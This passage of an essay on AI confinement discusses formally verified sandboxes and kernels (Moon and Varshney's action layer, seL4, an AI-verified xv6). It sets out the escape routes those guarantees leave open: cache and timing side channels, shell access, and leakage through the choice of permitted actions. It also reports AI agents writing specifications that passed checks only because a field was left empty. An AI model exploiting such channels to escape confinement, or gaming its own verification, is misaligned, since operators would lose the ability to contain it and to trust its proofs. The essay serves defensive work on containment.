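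The paper concludes that a more capable AI can't defeat the verified isolation layer through its action interface. The AI would need an error in the policy or a difference between the formal model and the running software, and the paper argues that this requirement doesn't weaken as AI improves. But a more capable AI is more likely to find such a flaw, even though its capability doesn't make the flaw any larger.

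The guarantee also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the model must pass through the verified layer. Covert channels can violate this assumption. For example, a program that slows down its neighbour by filling a shared cache has affected the outside world without requesting any action. Moon and Varshney exclude timing, side channels and hardware behaviour from their theorem and recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath the verified layer. They also warn that if the framework offers a general command shell, the guarantee is no stronger than the restrictions on that shell. A model that runs its own code has much the same access as one with a shell, so confining it still depends mainly on the kernel and the processor.

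The guarantee is limited even when every effect passes through the layer, because the policy $\Pi$ describes steps in a single run, whereas noninterference compares two runs with different secrets. The layer can guarantee that a model reads only approved files, but not that the model's choice of file is independent of a secret. Anyone who can see the sequence of permitted actions might therefore learn something about the secret.

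A narrow interface does make that leak easier to bound. If the model takes $n$ steps and has $N$ possible actions at each, the sequence of actions can carry at most $n \log_2 N$ bits, not counting information carried by its timing. The proved limit on steps gives $n$. $N$ must count every choice of file name or other detail, so it can be very large even with only four kinds of action.

### Better attackers

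In 2026, AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation recalls in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that AI code analysis produced mostly annoying junk in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. This is one person's account, but it fits with Anthropic's reports of issues in seL4's unverified code and with the cache channel that OpenAI's agents built when asked to.

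This suggests that operators should no longer count on gaps staying hidden, though none of it is evidence of a flaw in the seL4 theorem.

It also weakens a common argument for accepting less than proof. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds systems on seL4, argues in the same abstracts that security is a matter of economics and that the aim is to make attacks so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere. That makes sense for a bank, because criminals can choose another target, but a model in a sandbox may have nowhere else to go, and the operator pays for the computing time it would use to search for a way out.

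### Cheaper proofs

The same skills can help the people who build the sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework. The earlier proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel of similar size, matches its specification took a team of researchers several years. The comparison is rough, because the two theorems differ and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on years of research, but the difference in time is still very large.

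The xv6 proof also covers several things that seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out:

| | seL4 confidentiality proof | xv6 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Devices that access memory directly | excluded | disk controller included |
| Interrupts | timer only | timer and devices |
| Boot and assembly code | assumed correct | verified |
| Confidentiality between programs | proved for storage channels | not covered |
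| Timing channels | not covered | not covered |

The last two rows matter most for confinement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that an untrusted program can't corrupt the kernel, and that a program in xv6's own sandbox can't modify files it hasn't been given access to. But they state that their theorems don't rule out one process leaking data to another. The proof also assumes limits on how the cores may reorder memory operations, so it doesn't automatically apply to a chip that reorders them more freely.

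People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and the main abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. A proof checker verified the finished proof, which runs to about 1.6 million lines, so they didn't have to read it. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of RISC-V processors. Any such proof depends on a description of the hardware, and the RISC-V bug shows that this description can be wrong.

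Others report progress closer to the hardware and to seL4. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed a small group of agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler, a small verified control program and a RISC-V processor design, which Hickey sent for manufacture. No human wrote the processor's hardware code or reviewed the proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

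That benchmark result is relevant to time protection, where a planned change to the specification had broken more than 685 existing proofs. AI should make it easier to repair a proof whose statement is already known. But a benchmark score doesn't show that AI could finish the time protection proof, because people first had to find the right definitions and abandon an approach that didn't scale.

As proofs become easier to produce, it also becomes more important to check what they prove. Moon and Varshney had AI agents write their specifications. When the agents could see the implementation and the template didn't fit it, they left the relevant field unused. The safety condition then held only because there was nothing to check, yet the specification passed all three quality tests and Dafny accepted the proof. A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is the one the operator needs. If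 an untrusted model helps to verify its own sandbox, people can rely on the checker for the proofs, but they have to read the definitions, assumptions and final theorem themselves.

AI seems likely to help the defender more with the kernel and the attacker more with the processor. Proofs can remove whole classes of software bugs, leaving a model none of those bugs to find. After the xv6 work, verifying multicore kernels, device access and boot code looks feasible. But closing timing channels also depends on the processor. Outsiders can't prove much about most commercial designs because the makers keep them secret, while a model running on such a chip can still measure how it behaves.
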